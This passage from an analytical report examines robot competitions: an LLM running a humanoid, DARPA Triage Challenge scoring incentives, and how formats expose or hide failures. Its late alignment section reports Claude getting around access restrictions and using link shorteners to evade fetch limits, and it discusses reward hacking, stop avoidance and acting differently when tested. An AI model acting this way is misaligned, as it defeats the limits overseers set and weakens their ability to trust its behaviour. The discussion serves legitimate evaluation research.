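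General-purpose language models can also control a robot from start to finish. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis, the best model succeeded with a simulated humanoid in 61 of 100 episodes. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra control whole runs on 14 household tasks, most of which their own policy did badly. Astra averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the policy, but it was about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars per run.

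Before the evaluation, Astra had practised each task on other layouts. During practice it could save a scene, try one part of the task, check which goal conditions were true, and restore the scene if the attempt failed. It wrote down what worked. During the evaluation it could no longer restore scenes or check the goal conditions. The controller still reported when a movement had stalled, so Astra could plan again. But nothing measured contact or force, so Astra had to judge from images and finger positions whether a grasp was holding.

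One remaining fault was that Astra could get stuck in a loop when a task looked complete but was not. The run had not ended, so some condition was still unmet, but Astra could not identify which one. In a home, where no evaluator keeps the run going, a robot that misjudged the task in the same way would probably have stopped and left the job unfinished.

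## Finding and ranking casualties at the DARPA Triage Challenge

At the DARPA Triage Challenge, the robots' main output is a judgment. They send DARPA a report on each casualty they find, and DARPA compares it with what it knows about the actor or manikin playing that casualty. DARPA can therefore check the robots' judgments directly, whereas observers usually have to infer a household robot's misjudgment from what it drops or leaves undone. A robot can miss a casualty, invent one, or misjudge one it has found. DARPA's scoring rules determine how much each of these errors affects the score, and for some questions a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank.

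### Triage from two metres away

The challenge ran from November 2023 to November 2026 and simulated the first minutes after a disaster, when there are too many casualties for the medics to assess. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) emphasise severe bleeding and airway injuries, which can kill quickly but can be treated on the spot by medics. The robots may not touch anyone. The minimum distance from a casualty is 2 metres for ground robots and 1 to 10 metres for drones, depending on the drone's weight.

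*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team, Chiron, divided the work. Two drones searched from above with ordinary and thermal cameras. Three four-legged robots then walked up to the casualties with lidar, radar, microphones and more cameras, and a separate program estimated each sign of injury. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar mix of drones and ground robots, with dedicated algorithms for heart rate and breathing rate. The robots also have to talk to casualties. For example, DARPA defines a casualty's eyes as "closed" only if both lids are shut and the casualty doesn't respond to two spoken requests to open them.

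DARPA made the task harder each year. According to DARPA's *Challenge Event 1*, teams in 2024 had 20 to 30 minutes on each of three courses and did not have to report where the casualties were. In 2025 they did, on two courses with smoke, darkness and walking casualties. DART, a team led by the research organisation Battelle, had the highest score in both years. These are the 2025 results from DARPA's *Systems Competition*:

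| Team | One course | The other course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

Two more teams scored 36 and 0. DART won because of one very good run, and on the other course three teams beat it.

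RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, came third in 2024 and second in 2025. The university's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* reports that the team also won an award in 2025 for finding the most casualties. DART must therefore have led by assessing casualties more accurately or reporting them sooner.

The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that RoboScout won with custom-built drones and three Spot robots. In the scenario, a tornado had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, and others were walking around asking for help. Under the rules, the championship is a single run in which human medics work with the robots, so the win also depended on the medics.

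Before the final, a RoboScout engineer named Gaus said in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that people who are half-buried, hidden by foliage or missing a limb are hard to detect if the training data contained nobody like them. This was a general warning, not an analysis of a particular run. Someone who has just lost a limb is likely to be bleeding heavily, so a detector trained mostly on intact bodies could miss the people who most need help.

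### Chiron's inferred answers

The most detailed public record of misjudged casualties comes from the 2024 runs of Chiron, which placed fourth of 11 teams. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) covers two of the team's three runs, because a hardware failure before the third prevented the team from collecting consistent data.

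The two runs involved 20 casualties, one of whom the robots never located. There were nine questions about each casualty, or 180 in all. Chiron's perception programs answered only 55 of them and got 25 right. They never answered the question about head injuries.

The team filled the gaps with a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. Three experts in emergency medicine described the links, and the engineers turned their descriptions into probabilities. The experts said that losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, and the engineers gave links that strong a probability of 0.8 to 0.95. They gave a casualty with a head wound a 0.7 probability of having closed eyes. The network then answered all nine questions for every casualty the robots had located. It got 96 of its 171 answers right, which raised the team's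 score from 25 to 61 points out of 132 in one run and from 16 to 45 out of 108 in the other.

The share of correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, so the network did more than fill in blanks at random. But the number of wrong answers also rose, from 30 to 75. Wrong answers carried no penalty in 2024, so any answer would have raised the score on average.

Rusiecki and colleagues compare the network with a program that picks randomly from the permitted answers. Comparing it with a program that always gives the most common answer would be a stricter test. The network got 15 of 19 head-injury answers right without direct evidence about anyone's head, but a program that always answered "normal" might have done as well if most casualties had uninjured heads.

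The network was wrong about severe bleeding in 7 of the 19 casualties. The published counts combine missed bleeding with false alarms about uninjured casualties, although only the missed bleeding could kill someone.

False detections can also spread through such a network. Of the two papers on these runs, the 2025 one says the network treated the perception programs' labels as fact, while the 2026 one says it treated them as uncertain. The 2025 description is more plausible because the programs supplied no confidence figures. If it is right, a program that mislabeled a folded leg as an amputation would also have led the network to report severe bleeding.

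In 2025 DARPA started deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer gains *g* points, a wrong one loses *l*, and the software's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering then raises the expected score if

$$pg > (1-p)\,l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

For severe bleeding, DARPA gave 4 points for a correct answer and took away 2 for a wrong one, so answering raised a team's expected score if the answer was more than one third likely to be right. The only possible answers were "present" and "absent", and the likelier one was always at least 50% likely to be right, so answering was always better on average than leaving the question blank. For alertness, which covers eyes, speech and movement, DARPA gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 2 for a wrong one, so a team did better on average to leave a question blank if its best answer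 was less than 50% likely to be right.

Applying the 2025 points to the network's 2024 answers, without the bonuses for speed, gives a rough idea of the difference:

| Question | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 12 | 7 | +34 |
| Breathing trouble | 16 | 3 | +58 |
| Injuries to four body regions | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| Alertness | 23 | 34 | −22 |
| Total | 96 | 75 | +84 |

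The perception programs alone would have scored 18, so the network would still have been well worth using. But Chiron would have gained another 22 points by leaving every alertness question blank.

### When a doubtful report pays

At the 2026 final, DARPA tested the robots' abilities separately in four "gates" before the runs with medics. In Gate 1, robots had 15 minutes to find casualties. The score, before rounding, was

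$$S_1 = 100\cdot\max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T}(L_i-0.5K_i)}{C\,T}\right)$$

DARPA divides the run into *T* five-second intervals, or 180 in 15 minutes. *C* is the number of casualties on the course. *Lᵢ* is the number the team has correctly reported by the end of interval *i*, and *Kᵢ* is the number of false reports it has made by then. The max keeps the score from falling below zero. A team that reported every casualty at the start and made no false reports would score 100.

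A report counts in every remaining interval, so early finds are worth more. Suppose there are 10 casualties and a robot sends a report at minute 5, when two thirds of the run remains. A true report adds

$$100\times\frac{120}{10\times180}\approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

and a false one costs half as much, about 3.3 points. With *g* = 1 and *l* = 0.5, reporting pays above a probability of 0.5/1.5, or one third. At minute 14, a true report adds only 0.67 points and a false one costs 0.33, but the threshold is the same, because the time left affects gain and loss equally. A team whose score is already stuck at zero has even less reason for caution, since another false report may cost it nothing.

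A team that followed this rule strictly would send some reports that were more likely false than true. If each report had a 40% chance of being true, three in five would be false alarms, yet each would still gain 0.67 points on average if sent at minute 5. In a real disaster, each false alarm could send a medic to an empty spot. That may be acceptable if medics are plentiful and the spot is close, but the challenge is meant for situations where medics are scarce. DARPA does not explain why it set the penalty at half a casualty.

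The one-third rule compares reporting now with never reporting. A robot can also move closer and look again, which is often better. Suppose that *r* minutes remain and that a second look would settle the question. If the robot has nothing else to do, looking again first is better as long as it takes less than

$$\frac{r(1-p)}{2p}$$

minutes. With 10 minutes left and a probability of 50%, a second look is worth up to 5 minutes. At 90%, it is worth only about 33 seconds. So the formula does reward checking, but a robot that spends 5 minutes on one doubtful shape is not looking for anyone else.

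Teams could not withdraw a report. Each real casualty could match only one report, so if two robots reported one walking casualty as two people, the second report would presumably count as false. A report that gave the right spot but the wrong floor of a building would also not match the casualty.

DARPA also kept its staff from triggering false alarms. They wore yellow vests and helmets and, when safety allowed, stayed off the course or in zones that teams knew to ignore. This makes the scores fairer, but at a real disaster the robots would have to tell the injured from the rescuers and bystanders standing among them.

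### The hidden report limit

DARPA limited how many casualties a team could report in a run, "to discourage guessing and preserve network bandwidth", and did not disclose the limit beforehand. It gives no reason for withholding the limit, but teams might have used it to estimate the number of casualties if they had known it.

When the number of reports is limited, a doubtful report may use up a place that the team needs later. In the example with 10 casualties, a report at minute 5 with a 40% chance of being true is worth 0.67 points on average. If it takes the last place and a robot finds an unmistakably real casualty at minute 8, DARPA rejects the second report, which would have added 4.7 points. The doubtful report is worth sending only if the chance of needing the place later is below about one in seven.

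Teams did not know the limit, so they had to estimate that chance. A cautious team would set its threshold well above one third early in the run and lower it as time ran out. DARPA rejected surplus reports without penalty, so a team lost nothing by going over the limit at the end.

DARPA's underground search contest, the Subterranean Challenge of 2018–2021, also limited reports and allowed each team one human supervisor. Team CERBERUS won its $2 million top prize, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*. A limit does little to discourage guessing at the end of a run, because unused reports are worthless once time is up. If a false report only uses up one of the allowed reports, a supervisor with some left should use them on the best remaining candidates, however doubtful. Finding out how often supervisors did this would require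 the teams' report logs. The triage formula reduces the problem by penalizing false reports until the end, so a guess with a 10% chance of being true is never worth making unless the score is stuck at zero.

### Questions on which a guess always pays

In Gate 2, robots had five minutes to sort casualties into five categories: urgent with severe bleeding, urgent with an airway problem, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, and dead. DARPA used the same scoring formula as in Gate 1, but counted correct and incorrect categories instead of true and false reports. As in Gate 1, answering improved a robot's expected score only if the answer had more than a one-third chance of being correct. With five categories, even the most likely one can have a lower chance than that, so abstaining was sometimes better.

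Gate 3 removed that reason to abstain. One third of its score was for alertness, one third for evacuation priority and one third for detecting injuries. DARPA scored both alertness and evacuation priority as

$$\frac{T}{T+F+M}$$

where *T* is now the number of correct answers, *F* the number of wrong ones and *M* the number missing. A wrong guess adds one to *F*, and a blank adds one to *M*. The denominator is the same either way, so a blank never scores better than a guess, and a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average.

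With 10 casualties, each correct evacuation priority is worth 3.3 points and each correct alertness answer 1.1. A robot that has found a casualty but cannot assess them can pick one of the four evacuation priorities at random and gain 0.8 points on average. For alertness, a robot can answer "not testable", but only if an injury or obstruction makes assessment impossible, for instance because both eyelids are hurt, and not if it merely had a poor view.

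There is a good argument for requiring the software to report an evacuation priority, because somebody has to decide who leaves first and a weak guess may be better than no ranking. The argument is less convincing for alertness. A medic who reads that a casualty's eyes are closed will assume that a camera detected this, but the software may have inferred it from a head wound, as Chiron's network could. A year earlier, the two-point penalty had given teams a reason to leave such an answer out.

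Injury detection, the rest of the Gate 3 score, used the same ratio, but staying silent about an uninjured body region cost nothing. Let *D* be a team's ratio so far, and *n* its denominator. If a doubtful region is injured, reporting it gains 1/(*n* + 1) compared with silence. If it is uninjured, reporting it loses *D*/(*n* + 1). Reporting therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{D}{1+D}$$

A team with a perfect record should report a wound only if the probability that it is real exceeds one half. That threshold falls to one third for a team with a ratio of 0.5, and to one fifth for a team with a ratio of 0.25. The formula thus encourages teams with worse detectors to report wounds they are less sure of.

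The runs with medics gave teams another incentive to fill in blanks. DARPA did not score vital signs or alertness in those runs, but it scored a casualty's evacuation priority only if the team had also submitted answers for movement, speech and either heart rate or breathing rate. The likely purpose was to make teams gather information that medics need. But the rules list no penalty for a wrong value, so a team that was confident of a casualty's priority but could not measure their breathing had a reason to submit a made-up rate. Doing so would be reward hacking by the engineers rather than by a learning algorithm.

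### Calling a bleeding person dead

None of the four gates scored mistakes according to the harm they could do. In Gate 2, calling a person with severe bleeding dead had the same effect on a team's score as saying that an uninjured person could not walk. DARPA defines severe bleeding as needing treatment within five minutes, and a person wrongly called dead might not get it.

Gate 3 had the same weakness, and the definitions make a lethal mistake easy. An unresponsive but living casualty has the highest evacuation priority, and a dead one has the lowest. DARPA defines a dead casualty as one who is unresponsive and has no *detectable* vital signs. If a robot's radar misses shallow breathing, its software can apply the definition correctly and still move a living person from the highest priority to the lowest. The scoring penalizes that mistake no more than confusing the two middle priorities.

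The 2025 scoring was a little better because bleeding and breathing trouble were worth more points than other questions. But DARPA still deducted 2 points whether a robot missed severe bleeding or reported severe bleeding that was not there. If the scoring reflected harm, a robot would lose many more points for missing severe bleeding than for reporting it falsely.

The scoring of the 2026 medic runs came closest to accounting for harm. Casualties with life-threatening injuries died at set times unless a medic reached them early enough, and the share treated in time made up 20% of the score. Fast location and fast triage counted for 25% each, and evacuation priorities and choosing the right people for the first vehicles counted for 15% each.

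Suppose a course has 20 casualties, five of whom will die without treatment. If the software labels one of those five dead and the medics pass them by, the team loses 4 points for the missing treatment. If the software wrongly reports that a walking casualty cannot walk, the team loses at most 1.9 points. The lethal mistake loses more points only because the casualty goes untreated. If a medic ignored the robot's report and treated the person anyway, the team would keep the 4 points.

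Casualties who died during the run no longer counted towards the location and triage scores, because teams could ask for their positions. As written, this rule could cancel the triage penalty for misjudging those casualties while they were alive.

### Who may touch the controls

On every course, software had to do all the triage. People could not mark a casualty in an image, take a photograph, or confirm or reject the software's conclusions. This rule follows from the purpose of the challenge, which DARPA describes as developing ways to detect injury rather than new sensors or vehicles. An operator who corrected the software's answers would have hidden the errors the competition was meant to measure.

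The rules for navigation were less strict. Teams had to run their robots autonomously for at least 60% of the time to win the prize for Gate 1, and for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates to qualify for the medic runs. In the medic runs, reaching 60% earned a bonus of 15 points. On Gates 2 to 4, a team without robots could carry its sensors by hand. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes qualifying teams as passing the gates "at full autonomy", which is misleading because a person could steer for up to 40% of a run.

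DARPA says it wants approaches that are "mostly autonomous", and that every team must be able to take over in an emergency. It gives no reason for setting the threshold at 60%. The threshold is also abrupt. In a 30-minute medic run, people could use the controls for 12 minutes and the team would keep its 15-point bonus, but one more second would forfeit it. Since early finds are worth the most, a team would probably do best to use much of its 12 minutes at the start.

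To measure teleoperation time, DARPA drew a boundary of about 1.2 metres around the team's computers and set aside a table for the handheld controllers. Each time someone stepped over the boundary or touched the table, DARPA counted at least one second of teleoperation. DARPA does not say why it chose this method, but officials can see a person reach for a controller much more easily than they can tell which commands affected a robot.

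The split between autonomous and teleoperated time measures what the operators do, which is not quite the same as what the robots do by themselves. A drone sitting on the ground with nobody at the controls adds to the autonomous time. If an operator steers one of ten robots, the whole period counts as teleoperation, even though the other nine are working alone. An operator watching live video could also drive a robot towards someone lying in the rubble. The software would still have to detect the person, but the operator would have helped by pointing the robot in the right direction. A high score for finding casualties may therefore reflect the operator's help as well as good software.

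At the gates and in the championship, DARPA also limited this kind of help by keeping the operators' tent away from the course and disqualifying any run in which someone described the course or the casualties over the radio. The rules list no exemption for takeovers made for safety, so an operator who prevented an accident used up some of the team's allowance. Operators still had a strong incentive to intervene, because hitting a casualty ended the run immediately.

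DARPA treats such a collision as an unsafe condition because many of the casualties are live actors. A drone that loses its radio link normally flies back to its launch point, which is sensible outdoors but likely to cause a crash inside a building. DARPA therefore told teams to make small drones land where they were if they lost contact indoors, although a drone that had landed on the course could not take off again during that run.

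Under the rules, a team keeps the points it earned before a collision. In a 15-minute search for 10 casualties, a team whose robot hit someone at minute 2 would miss out on almost the whole score. If the robot hit someone at minute 14, the team would miss out on at most two thirds of a point for each casualty it had not yet found, and would lose nothing if it had found them all.

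## Which failures competition formats expose and which they hide

Hitting a casualty ends a run in the Triage Challenge, while dropping a dish in BEHAVIOR may carry no penalty. Rules like these largely determine which errors people notice afterwards. The table compares the formats of eight events.

| Competition | Who controls the robot | Who can stop it | What the score rewards | What ends a run | Public record afterwards |
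|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | Software | DARPA's chase drivers and control centre | A fast finish, with time penalties for dangerous driving | Finishing or disqualification | Team papers, MIT's logs, a joint crash analysis |
| Indy Autonomous Challenge duels, 2022 | Software | The car's own safety checks, and race control by flag | Passing at ever higher speeds | A failed pass, a spin or a crash | Team papers with some measurements |
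| Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), 2024–2026 | Software | The car's own safety checks, and race control by flag | Finishing first | The finish, a safety stop or a crash | Team papers, news reports |
| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | Operators and software together | The operators, while the link works | Tasks completed, then speed, in the better of two runs | The last task, or the end of the hour | Team papers, a survey of teams, video |
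| World Humanoid Robot Games 100 metres, 2026 | Software | Unclear, though a padded mat did much of the stopping | Speed to the line | Crossing the line | Times, video, news reports |
| RoboCup humanoid soccer, 2026 | Software | Referees, who can send a robot off | Goals | The end of the match | Results, team papers, B-Human's code |
| BEHAVIOR, 2026 | Software | Nobody | Share of goal conditions met at the end | Meeting every condition, or running out of time | Scores, team papers |
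| Triage Challenge, 2026 | Software for triage, with people steering part of the time | The operators | Early and correct reports | The time limit, or hitting a casualty | Rules, scores, a few team papers |

In the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, software alone drove the cars, and outsiders could use MIT's logs to check how its software had represented the car's surroundings. Other physical competitions usually lack either full autonomy or public logs. The information teams release seems to depend less on the rules than on whether the teams are universities or companies looking for customers.

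### The case that competitions expose failures

In *Robot Competitions* (2006), Behnke criticised what he called "proof by video". A robot that works once on film may fail the next time, or in a slightly different room. At a competition, someone else chooses the place, the hour and the task. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024), about a contest for remotely operated robots, makes the same argument. A team can test its own robot only in situations it has thought of. KAIST, for example, had not thought of a longer drill bit before the Robotics Challenge.

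Other teams' robots create situations that nobody designed. A professional driver hired to test MIT's car, Talos, probably would not have imitated Skynet's stop-start movement. Both cars had passed their qualifying tests, and the weakness in how Talos treated slow cars had serious consequences only when Talos met robots that hesitated.

Failure at a competition is also public, because the audience sees the bad runs as well as the good ones. Anderson, Baltes and Cheng (2011) point out in *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* that negative results are much harder to find in the scientific literature, where researchers choose what to report.

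Rival teams have reasons to investigate each other's failures. After the Urban Challenge collision, engineers from MIT and Cornell each had half of the evidence and an interest in checking the other half. A company investigating a crash between two of its own cars would have no such check. In RoboCup, rivals have run B-Human's stand-up routine on their own robots, a more demanding test than most laboratory results get.

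### The case that competitions hide them

Officials and operators often stop a robot before anyone can see what it would have done. DARPA paused cars in five of the seven collisions and close calls of 2007. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes search missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge. In one mission, a robot was trying to climb a steep ramp, and staff stopped it because they expected it to fall. Stopping it was sensible, but it meant nobody could find out whether the robot would have turned back.

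Scoring can encourage such stops. *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) describes the winning entry in a contest where robots pick up T-shirts, load them and smooth them flat. A fully autonomous run earned the highest multiplier, so nobody steered the robot's arms. But when an attempt was clearly failing, the team stopped it and reset, because a doubtful recovery would have used time they could spend earning points elsewhere. These resets cut off the part of the attempt where any unsafe recovery would have happened. The people watching, rather than the robot, also made the important judgment that the attempt was failing.

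Operators can compensate for weak software without meaning to mislead anyone. In an underground run described in *CERBERUS* (2022), a bug kept sending a four-legged robot home when it should have been exploring. After 54 minutes, the human supervisor gave up on autonomous exploration and directed the robot by hand. The run produced three correct reports, and the score showed no sign of the bug, which is public only because the team chose to write about it.

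Competition scores can also hide failures of perception. Team CSIRO Data61, from Australia, tied for the top score in the final of the Subterranean Challenge with detectors that raised many false alarms. An operator checked every detection before sending it to DARPA. Teams could send only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so passing on unchecked detections would have been disastrous for the team's score. The limit gave teams a strong reason to check their reports, and this checking kept the software's mistakes out of the score.

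Teams also prepare for the test they expect, as the Urban Challenge entrants did after Area A. *Research Challenges and Progress in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation Competitions* (2021) lists this as the main drawback of fixed tasks, because teams over-engineer their solutions or work around the rules. According to Anderson and colleagues, the angled floor panels in RoboCup Rescue's easiest arena gave teams more reason to build for those panels than for rough ground in general.

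A score combines many causes in one number. Behnke notes that a robot may do badly because its perception was disturbed, its software made a wrong decision, or a motor failed. A failure can even raise the score. Robohub reports that MIT's Atlas got a point at the Robotics Challenge for falling across the finish line. Video of a fall doesn't show its cause either.

A team's own explanation could fill this gap, but many teams break up before they write one. *Robots Assembling Machines* (2019), about an assembly contest held in Japan the year before, reports only one team known to have published an article on its system and experiences.

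The two arguments are partly compatible. Anderson and colleagues make the first, but they also concede that it may be "much less obvious" why something went wrong. Competitions are good at showing that a machine fails outside its laboratory, but explaining the failure takes further work with good records. The best example is the study of the MIT–Cornell collision, which depended as much on the two teams' logs and cooperation as on DARPA's rules.

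### What researchers have measured

Behnke wanted competitions to add tests of individual subsystems. The European project RoCKIn did this at its first competition, in Toulouse in November 2014, with ten teams. Robots carried out whole tasks, such as fetching things for an elderly woman called Granny Annie, and also took separate tests of single abilities. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the first round of the speech test, the best system identified the right action in 76% of cases but the right object or place in only 28%. It would often have recognized a request to fetch something without identifying what to fetch. A spectator who saw that robot return with the wrong object could just as easily have blamed its camera or arm.

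RoCKIn's division of tests into whole tasks and single abilities spread to the outdoor rescue contest euRathlon and then to the European Robotics League, according to *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023). Lima (2017) acknowledges in *The RoCKIn Project* that separate tests of single abilities can't detect faults in how the parts work together. Skynet's inconsistent treatment of the lane boundary was such a fault, since its recovery routine and its traffic software might each have passed a separate test.

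The project proposed connecting the two kinds of test with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among partners. It gives each module its average contribution to the score over every order in which the modules could be added. If a robot scores 10 points with both speech and grasping but 0 with either alone, each module gets 5. This measures how much a module matters in general but can't identify which one failed in a particular run.

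Robinson and colleagues came closest to measuring the failures that operators hide. They compared six missions in which an operator could direct the robots with six in which the robots moved autonomously. The robots found about 90 of 96 objects with an operator's help and about 80 without it, and one pair of missions accounts for most of the difference. Staff made two emergency stops in the missions with an operator and three in the autonomous ones. Five stops are far too few to show that operators made the robots safer, though the researchers calculate a 34% lower rate of stops with an operator.

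The tables also give a review time for detections in both groups, so a person apparently still screened the reports when the robots moved by themselves. The comparison therefore covers navigation, and the software's false alarms would have stayed hidden in both groups. One operator remembered an earlier cave run in which people took control because they did not trust the software, and rolled the robots over.

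Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, report on a contest in Nancy in November 2024 with 15 robot platforms. In the household league, a program chose each command at random, and in the harder tasks referees also chose the kitchen at random. The robots' difficulties with cupboards, drawers and dishwashers, considerable even in the kitchens they preferred, grew worse in the others. For each step of a task completed without another team's software or hardware, the score was

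$$M = l\left[b\left(1+\frac{q}{50}\right)-p\right]$$

Here *b* is the base score, *q* is a referee's mark out of 10 for how well the robot did the step, and *p* is the penalties, such as those for collisions. The factor *l* is at most 1 and is lower for less autonomous methods. With *b* = 10, *q* = 5, *p* = 3 and *l* = 1, the robot gets 8 points. A robot that fails the step gets nothing, whether it stopped safely or drove into the cupboard, so collisions lower a score only when the robot succeeds.

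Serra and colleagues also suspect that the scoring sometimes favoured teleoperation, even though teleoperated steps earned fewer points. As an invented example, suppose teleoperation halves the points for a one-step task but almost always works, and the best of three attempts counts. Autonomy then earns more on average only if the robot has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, which requires a success rate above about 21% per attempt. Fully autonomous handling of objects was rare at Nancy, so many teams may have been below that rate.

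Field trials can reveal failures that competitions miss. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) followed three service robots from controlled tests into public places between 2023 and 2025. They argue that competitions fall short of real conditions because they rely on structured, repeatable scenarios. In a closed-off part of an underpass in Ulm, a sweeping robot cleaned up all ten coffee spills. In a later test in the same underpass, it spread the coffee around. Each test was run only once, so the results illustrate the gap but don't measure its size.

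The most useful result came from a litter-collecting robot in a Munich park. The panel had laid out 23 items, and the robot missed seven, mostly because it was steering around people. A competition that counted only litter would have penalised it for avoiding them. The robot's log listed 219 items from the same run. Most of the difference was real litter that was already in the park, but the software had also counted rotten leaves as cigarette butts. Because a log includes the software's errors, researchers also need an independent record of what was there.

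### Alignment concerns that a competition could test

A competition can show when a robot misreads a situation if it records both what the software represented and what was true. The Triage Challenge does this for casualties, because DARPA knows each one's condition. RoCKIn did it for position, using cameras around the arena to track each robot, which was supposed to record where its software placed it. Researchers can measure any difference between the two positions as a software error, even if nothing went wrong in the run. A sprint with similar equipment could show the same kind of error, but the published times and videos can't.

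It is harder to detect when a robot relaxes its constraints under pressure. The format has to put the robot in difficulty, and someone has to see which limits the software relaxes. The Urban Challenge met both conditions, which is why Skynet's recovery routine is so well documented. Almost every other format puts robots under pressure with a time limit or an opponent, but a relaxed limit affects the score only if it leads to a collision or a penalty. Trained policies may have no written constraint, so a log could not show one being switched off. Researchers would have to compare behaviour instead, for example by measuring whether a robot passes closer to people as its time runs out.

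Software agents that work on computers have also worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's language model, Claude, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. These workarounds differ from Skynet's because nobody wrote them in advance. Cornell's engineers had specified which limits the car could relax and in what order, so they could find the step in the code and change it. With Claude, there is no such step to change and no complete list of what it might try next.

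The reward hacking seen in competitions is mostly done by people. In 2005, RoboCup Rescue multiplied a team's score when its robot detected the same victim with several kinds of sensor. Anderson and colleagues explain that an operator could spot a victim through the camera and then use heat, motion and carbon dioxide detectors to report that victim again. This rewarded teams for buying sensors. The leading football and household robots did not train on match rules or contest scores, so the contests were unlikely to expose hacking by a learned policy. The plate-dropping robot in *OopsieVerse*, from a laboratory comparison, is better evidence of such hacking.

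Physical competitions reveal little about whether a robot's software would try to avoid being stopped if it had the chance. This is because a good emergency stop, like DARPA's disable command in 2007, works regardless of what the software does. RoCKIn gave a referee a red button, and entrants in DARPA's desert races had to demonstrate their emergency stops before they could start, but these tests mainly show that the stop works.

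The yellow flag in A2RL is closer to the alignment problem because the planning software itself has to act on it. The cars reportedly obeyed it too literally. A more demanding test would take a policy that had lost points from being stopped during training and send it a stop request just before it scored. No published account of these competitions describes such a test.

Organisers reasonably prevent most harm to bystanders by keeping them away, but this also means nobody sees how the robots behave around them. The Triage Challenge is the main exception, since its robots approach live actors. RoCKIn disqualified any robot that hit Granny Annie, and the European Robotics League's *ERL Consumer Benchmarking* specifies penalties or disqualification for damaging objects or the test site. These rules cover direct contact, but Memmesheimer and colleagues also warn about indirect harm, such as a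 litter robot that collects someone's medical supplies or knocks over a charcoal grill. They add that industrial safety tests are generally designed for healthy working adults who know about the machine, while a park has children in it. Organisers could test for these dangers with dummies and props, though a dummy can't act like a child running after a ball.

Ordinary competitions cannot show whether a robot behaves differently when unobserved, because every run is observed. This hardly matters for the hand-written planners of 2007, which had no representation of being observed. It matters more for robots controlled by general-purpose language models, which might recognise the signs of a test. To check for this, organisers would need to run the same model in matched situations, some with obvious signs of an evaluation and some without, and record both. These trials would be cheap to run in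 simulation, but the model might recognise a simulated kitchen as a test. A real home would be more convincing but would raise problems of consent.

### Changes that would reveal more

#### Published logs

RoCKIn made recording mandatory but did not strictly enforce this in its first year. Amigoni and colleagues counted complete data for 52 of 76 runs. The share rose from 43% on the first day to 91% on the last, so teams can learn to record quickly. Some teams used the tracking data to fix bugs during the competition, which is a good argument for persuading reluctant entrants to record. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) also lists software and field data that the winning team released.

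Recording logs uses computing power and the time of people trying to win. Companies may also refuse to enter if rivals can study their data. Organisers could keep the logs confidential and release only the minute around a crash, or release everything a year later. Someone also has to record which software was running. Memmesheimer and colleagues could not report the exact versions afterwards, even with an expert panel and three years.

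A recording of camera images and motor commands may not be enough to explain a trained policy's decision. Lima passes on a suggestion that robots should also log their current goal and their software's estimate of progress toward it. Another suggestion is a public display of whether the robot's software registers a grasp, so that spectators could see when the display showed "holding cup" but the hand was empty. Teams would have to build these estimates into their software, and an estimate separate from the policy may not reflect what the policy acts on, as Robot Learning Collective found in BEHAVIOR.

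Good logs would also reduce the problem of early stops. Engineers could load the situation into a simulator and run the software on from the moment of the stop, much as Unimore did with its car's sensor fault after the first A2RL final. For a near-collision between two teams, they would need both teams' software.

#### Intervention counts

The Triage Challenge measures how long people spend at the controls, and Robinson and colleagues analysed the operators' commands from mission logs. Both methods are more informative than multiplying a score by a declared level of autonomy. Under the T-shirt rules, a run counts as fully autonomous whether the team halts one failing attempt or ten. A list of every halt, with its time and reason, would show how much the result depended on human judgment.

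Someone has to keep that list and decide what belongs on it, which is a lot of work when a team has ten robots. The larger danger is that organisers will use the count to deduct points, which would make operators hesitate to step in when a robot was about to hurt someone. It would be safer to publish the count next to the score without letting it affect the ranking, at least for interventions made to prevent harm.

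#### Credit for justified abstention

Many formats treat caution as failure. RoCKIn gave a robot that "stops working" the same penalty as one that bumped into furniture, and its published list of penalties did not distinguish a breakdown from a deliberate halt. It also ranked robots first by how much of the task they completed and used penalties only to break ties. A robot that achieved all five of Granny Annie's goals but dropped several things therefore ranked above one that achieved four without a mistake.

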